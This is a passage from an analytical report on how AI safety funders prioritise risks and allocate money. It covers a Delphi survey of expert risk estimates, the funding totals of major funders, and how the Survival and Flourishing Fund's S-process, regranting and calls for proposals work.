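Such details are worth checking because four of the authors have commercial interests in the field. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluation, security assessment and auditing to AI companies and governments, and two of them own shares in it. According to the disclosure statement, Irregular could profit if people adopt the recommendations on red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and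 the study recommends a risk framework and permission rules for such agents. The statement links four of the ten projects with the highest cost-effectiveness scores to Irregular or Watertight AI.

RAND responded by sending the study to reviewers who had no financial stake in the recommendations. It gave them the full disclosure statement and asked whether anything in the method could favour the companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a serious safeguard, although the statement does not include the reviewers' answers. The scores came from invited experts, which limits what the authors could have influenced, but the authors chose the formula and the new importance scale, and they counted the existing efforts.

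None of this shows that the companies' interests affected the ranking, and the omission removed one of Irregular's own services from a prominent list. A funder who is still worried could ask people who sell neither audits nor red-teaming to rate the same projects.

### A ranking of risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025.

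For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

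| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

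Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by average severity, calculated by multiplying each level from 1 to 5 by its probability and adding the results. The top five scores are between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little. The formula also gives each step up the scale equal weight. A risk with a 50% chance of "negligible" harm and a 50% chance of "catastrophic" harm scores 3, the same as a risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm. For deaths and injuries, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, while "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths.

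This is why false information ranks fifth on severity, close behind dangerous capabilities, although its chance of causing a catastrophe is only 12.8%. A funder concerned with catastrophes should rank by the probabilities in the table instead.

Those probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that the participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have estimated probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

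### Does the gap between the scenarios show what money can fix?

Saeri and colleagues say that they did not ask how tractable each risk is, so the fall between the two scenarios is not a direct measure of tractability. They give three possible reasons for the larger falls: those risks may be easier to reduce, measures against them may already be under way, or a higher starting point may leave more room to fall. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, does introduce some of the participants' comments as views on tractability.

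Comparing proportional falls partly removes the third reason. The risks from dangerous capabilities and competition both fall by about 10 percentage points, or 44% of the first risk and 58% of the second. If a higher starting point explained everything, we might expect these proportions to be about equal. However, the estimates are uncertain (the 95% interval for competition runs from 12.0% to 21.6%), and the published figures for the second scenario are rounded, so the difference may not mean much.

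The second scenario has no budget, so even a precise figure would not show how to spend money. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario's description short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The gap also measures the effect of a whole set of policies, not the return on the next million spent.

The falls can't be added together either. Competition between developers is dangerous mostly because it leads companies to release unsafe systems, so its harm overlaps with the harm from misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Designing a weapon with AI could count under both of the first two risks in the table.

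### Using the survey to set weights

The probabilities could still help a funder weight its objectives. Suppose the invented funder replaces its own estimates with the figures for weapons and cyberattacks (21%), misalignment (17%) and power centralisation (18%), and considers the three outcomes equally bad. Programme A would then remove 186 basis points of risk, or 46.5 per $1 million. C would remove 44.3 per $1 million, D 37.2 and B 20.5.

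A therefore overtakes C, which came first with the funder's original probabilities. But the lead is small. If losing control of AI were 20% worse than the other two outcomes, C would be first again.

It is also strange to treat the survey's outcomes as equally bad. The survey counts a cyberattack that costs $100 billion as a catastrophe, whereas the funder may be thinking of a permanent loss of human control. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. Before using the numbers, the funder should either adjust the probabilities to its own definition of each outcome or weight the survey's outcomes by how bad they are.

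### What this means for the four kinds of work

Evaluation work has the strongest support. It takes up most of the top places on O'Brien and colleagues' list, and the assessment protocols and red-teaming specifications come second and third in Gekker and colleagues' full results. This agreement is more convincing because the two groups of experts answered different questions. Still, many of the first group may work on evaluation, and the second study measures effort, not money. Neither result shows whether programme C's particular test would change anybody's decision.

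Some work to prevent misuse ranks low even though misuse ranks high as a risk. More experts in the Delphi study named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns (26.8%) than named any other risk. But in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, defending models against attempts to get round their safeguards ranks 51st of the 76 areas with enough ratings, and limiting what models can learn to do ranks 62nd, though only four or five people rated each. Evaluations for biological and cyber risks rank much higher, so a funder worried about misuse might do better to consider some evaluation proposals as well as safeguards like programme A's.

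Alignment research is too varied to have one rank. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranks 13th, and controlling models that developers don't trust ranks 15th. Debate, in which AI systems argue while a human judges, ranks 32nd, and using AI feedback to train other AI systems ranks 69th. A funder can ask which of these methods programme B would use, but can't conclude from these ranks that B is better or worse than the other three programmes.

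The evidence on governance work is the hardest to use. The Delphi participants gave governments, regulators and standards bodies much of the responsibility for reducing AI risks, but this does not show that grants for governance work are promising. Gekker and colleagues' experts considered only government actions related to security, and rated several of them as highly important and very hard to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues' experts did not rate any governance work. The funder cannot fill this gap by combining the studies, because a promise score of 18 and a cost-effectiveness of 0.18 have no common unit.

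Saeri and colleagues suggest another Delphi study, to assess how effective and tractable different mitigations are. It would help a funder choose between a campaign for an audit law and a grant for alignment research only if the same experts estimated how much risk each would remove for the same sum.

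## How do AI safety funders divide their money in practice?

AI safety funders more often publish how much they give than how they divide it among kinds of work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where people post grant proposals in public, collects the totals. Manifund calls its numbers rough and often best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. These are its figures for the nine largest funders on 1 November 2026.

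| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Technical safety, security, policy, training and careers |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Grants it recommends to large donors, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
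| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Whatever its funders and evaluators choose |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research |

The $409 million for Coefficient is the sum of two funds' public grant lists. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The two figures for 2025 don't conflict, because the $409 million covers every grant on the two lists and the $351 million covers certain kinds of work.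 But Coefficient doesn't say whether the $351 million includes policy grants, so readers can't work out its governance spending by subtracting one figure from the other.

The 2026 figures for the next two funders are less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of the grants. The $250 million figure is Manifund's estimate for the year. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. It now says only that it directed over $75 million to all causes in 2025 and expects to direct substantially more in 2026.

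Manifund's table leaves out governments. In Britain, the AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million that includes money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two of the funders in the table also contribute, so adding the pool to the table would count some private money twice. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and NSF run AI Forge, which makes one-year awards of about $1.5 million to university teams for technical work such as interpretability and control.

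### Why nobody can compute the split

None of these totals is broken down into misuse, alignment, evaluation and governance work, and even a complete list of grants would not provide that breakdown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists every organisation and amount, but gives the purpose of nearly every grant as "general support". An organisation that tests models and also briefs governments can spend such a grant on either activity.

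Funders also often support the same organisations. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. It plans to spend the money on both research and field-building.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives a minimum and a maximum for the fund's grants to each cause. The minimum counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on that cause, and the maximum counts every organisation that might. For AI the range is narrow, from $28.2 million to $30.6 million, because few grantees divide their time between AI and something else. The ranges for the four kinds of AI safety work would be much wider, because the whole grant to a group that does both evaluation and governance would count towards both maximums and neither minimum.

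Any funder that wants to equalise marginal returns needs to know what others already spend in each area.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes its recommendations using the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed. Tallinn, an investor, provided all the money for the 2025 round. The funder first appoints outside evaluators, called recommenders. Each recommender describes the value of funding an applicant with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those points.

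If the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar after a grant of *x* is

*v* × (1 − *x* ÷ *m*)

where *v* is the value of the first dollar and *m* is the useful maximum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender sets *v* at 10 and *m* at $200,000, and that the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 4 to that recommender. The applicant gets $120,000. If the recommender believes that it could use $400,000, it gets $240,000, even though its first dollar is worth no more than before. Applicants therefore have a reason to ask for a lot. A recommender who doubts the larger plan can keep *m* at $200,000 and bend the curve so that it stays high until close to that amount.

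Recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves. In the 2023 round, they voted on which disagreements to discuss (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Meanwhile, the funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much it values deferring to that person's judgement. Software distributes the money in small amounts, such as $1,000. Each amount goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, then to the applicant whom that recommender values most. The software then moves along both curves and repeats the process until it has allocated the budget.

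The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process produces only recommendations. Its funders make the final decisions and can also make grants outside those recommendations.

Because the curves cover amounts larger than the actual budget, the software can also show where extra money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives results for another $5 million and another $15 million. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, would get $780,000 of the $5 million or $950,000 of the $15 million, while METR would get $220,000 or $1.21 million. Which of the two gets more therefore depends on how much is added. The $15 million results are less reliable, because Tallinn's curves for the recommenders did not extend that far and the fund had to extrapolate.

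### Taking turns and averaging

Suppose that a funder has $2 million, trusts two recommenders equally, and makes grants of $1 million to two projects, P and Q. The recommenders give these values (all invented):

| | P, first $1M | P, second $1M | Q, first $1M | Q, second $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recommender | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Second recommender | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 5 |

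If the funder averages the values, it funds Q twice, because both 6 and 5 are higher than 4.5. If the recommenders take turns, the first chooses P and the second chooses Q, so each project gets $1 million.

By the average values, funding Q twice is worth 11 points and funding both projects is worth 10.5, so taking turns loses half a point. But the average may not describe what either recommender expects. Funding both is worth 15 points if P's champion is right and 6 if the other recommender is right, so the funder should fund both only if it is more than 56% confident in the champion. In the S-process, the funder can express that confidence through its curves for the recommenders.

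An advantage of taking turns is that the two recommenders don't need a common scale. If the first recommender tripled every number, P would win a place under simple averaging, with 13.5 points against 12 for Q. The result of turn-taking would stay the same, because neither recommender's order of preference would change.

It also gives recommenders an incentive to hide their favourites. Suppose the first recommender valued the first $1 million for Q at 10, slightly above P. With small steps, the two recommenders would share the cost of that $1 million. The first would then spend the remaining $500,000 on P, and the second would spend another $500,000 on Q. The first recommender would value this outcome at 17 points. If the first recommender pretended not to care about Q, the second would pay for the first $1 million of Q alone, leaving the first with $1 million for P and an outcome worth 19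 points. Discussion makes the pretence harder to keep up, and a funder who notices it can defer less to that recommender in future.

Since 2025, the fund has combined the two methods by adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which uses an average of all the recommenders' curves, weighted so that each has equal influence. Individual recommenders still direct most of the money. The synthetic recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025 and, according to Manifund, $10.40 million of the $63.13 million for the main round of 2026.

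### What champions add and what they risk

The fund designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes. Two grants from 2025 illustrate this. PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, of which $1,002,000 came from the three recommenders in one track. FAR.AI received a recommendation of $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the synthetic average. The other recommenders may have seen that PIBBSS already had enough money, so these figures don't show that they disliked it.

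Unusual projects benefit most from this arrangement. Suppose each of twelve recommenders independently has a 20% chance of recognising what is good about such a project. At least one will do so 93% of the time, but a majority will do so less than 1% of the time. However, if each recommender also has an independent 5% chance of badly overrating a harmful project, at least one will overrate it 46% of the time. Funding a project on one recommender's support therefore makes sense when the worst likely outcome is wasted money, but a project that could do harm needs another check.

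In 2025, $9.71 million of the recommendations were pledges to match other people's donations, including $994,000 of the money for PIBBSS. Recipients can claim this money only if outside donors also think they are worth supporting.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, can also refuse to handle a grant. It asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals that might do harm, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). It chose organisations that it had funded or worked with, and especially wanted views from those active in the same field as the proposal. Organisations in the same field know it well, but they may compete with the applicant for money.

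This check caused trouble in 2026. Manifund quotes the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, as saying that the round's process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company did not facilitate some applications they had recommended. A veto makes harmful grants less likely, but it also reduces the independence that makes champions useful.

### Area budgets, regranting and calls for proposals

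Funders can also set a budget for each area in advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs separate "tracks" for proposals that promote freedom or fairness, but these are not fixed budgets, because the money does not stay within the estimates for each track.

| Track | Estimate for 2025 | Recommended by its recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $6M–$12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom | $2M–$4M | $13.99M |
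| Fairness | $2M–$4M | $1.80M |

Recommenders could also fund applications aimed at other tracks, and often did. Fixed budgets would have guaranteed the fairness track at least $2 million, but they would have limited the freedom track's recommenders to less than a third of the money they actually directed. The S-process lets the funder move money to the recommenders whose judgement it trusts most, which avoids the losses that separate budgets cause but doesn't protect an area whose recommenders the funder trusts less.

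Regranting gives individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement, usually much faster than a committee would. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "speculators" who can each approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000 between rounds. Manifund's regrantors also decide independently, and Manifund can pay out within days. In the 2025 Survival and Flourishing Fund round, speculators had already given $6.74 million to organisations on the final list, and about 9% of that exceeded what the full process later recommended. If the recommenders' later judgement was better, that excess was a modest loss in return for funding organisations earlier.

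Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, combines regranting with the S-process. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), funders can rank projects themselves or defer to evaluators, and those who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and one would give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally, and the second funder pays the rest. Funders can also give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of these individuals gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project refills the individual's budget.

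Lightcone Commons relies on champions even more than the S-process does, because no participant can block another's grant. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend spending now instead of saving.

In a call for proposals, the funder chooses the topic and researchers compete for the money. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for work on detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Such grants are easier to classify than general support, and they help a funder fill a gap it has already identified. But a call won't attract ideas outside its topic, and it can be slow. Schmidt Sciences was due to announce the results of two calls in summer 2026, but Manifund found no announcement by November.

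### A few funders and a few advisers

Manifund's figures for 13 funders add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient gave 72%. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, its share will fall to 54% of about $1.85 billion, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation and other funders are growing. These shares leave out governments and double-count some grants, but they explain why critics worry that a few people's views shape the whole field. An approach that Coefficient considers unpromising has to find support from funders who have much less money between them.

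The number of funders also overstates the variety of donors and opinions. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient, provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and also funds Lightcone Commons. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and now evaluate for Lightcone Commons. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences.

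A typical grant at Coefficient now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Requiring so few approvals has some of the benefits and risks of the champion system, but with larger sums.

Coefficient Giving's staff also see a shortage of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its grantmakers, argues that most of the money philanthropists want to give is held up because very few people advise on it. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post was meant to attract applicants, but Coefficient Giving itself also names staff time as the main limit on its impact. It is responding by hiring more people, helping start new organisations and looking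 for other donors.

Hiring would speed up decisions and might bring in new views, but the new staff would still spend the same donors' money. Other funders have tried to spread control more widely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its matching pledges are partly meant to diversify funding sources. Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors and says none of them dominates.

### Is advocacy short of money?

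Critics also say that funders give too little to advocacy, such as campaigns for AI laws, compared with research. The published totals can't settle this, for the same reason they can't show the split among the four kinds of work. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2.9 million, or about 9% of the total, for three groups that campaign on AI policy: the AI Policy Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This figure is a minimum, since other grantees also do some advocacy.

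A small share for campaigns would not by itself prove the critics right, because technical research may need expensive computing power, while a campaign mostly needs staff.

There is some evidence that funders' own constraints affect these grants. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its departing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. Survival and Flourishing Corp says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. This could rule out some merely confrontational campaigns as well as some harmful ones.

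Some funders have responded with more money or staff for policy. Longview counted US policy advocacy among the underfunded areas it supported in 2025, and Coefficient recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Tallinn's published priorities include liability laws and limits on AI development.

A funder's investments can also affect how it divides its money. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends partly on OpenAI, which new laws might restrict, so grantees may doubt that the foundation would pay for a campaign against the company's interests. Coefficient and its main donors by default donate their shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

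### Did the grants work?

Funders report the size of their grants far more readily than the results. Coefficient says moving money isn't its goal, and treats its rising totals as a sign that it is finding more good opportunities. But the totals show only how much it spent on opportunities its grantmakers expected to be good. Halcyon Futures, which helps start safety organisations, reports 30 new organisations and $500 million in later funding. The $500 million partly measures whether other funders agreed with Halcyon.

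Some reviews cover how grants were made instead of what they achieved. Manifund's grantmaking.ai programme gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in a round that closed in July 2026. It published a retrospective on 14 August, too early to know whether the projects had reduced any risk. The Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024. The fund's successor has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026.

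Paying for completed work avoids part of the problem, because the funder can judge the result first. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. But a prize doesn't help researchers who need the money before they can start. Habryka encourages funders on Lightcone Commons to give larger budgets to people who made past grants that turned out to have a large impact. This is useful only if the later assessment uses evidence that wasn't available when they made the grants.

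The S-process could provide a stronger test, because it records how much each recommender valued each applicant. A fund could follow up the applicants that only just received money and those that only just missed out. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in what they achieved would be some evidence of the grants' effects. With about 90 grants a year, only a few applicants would be that close to the cut-off, so the fund would need several rounds to learn much.
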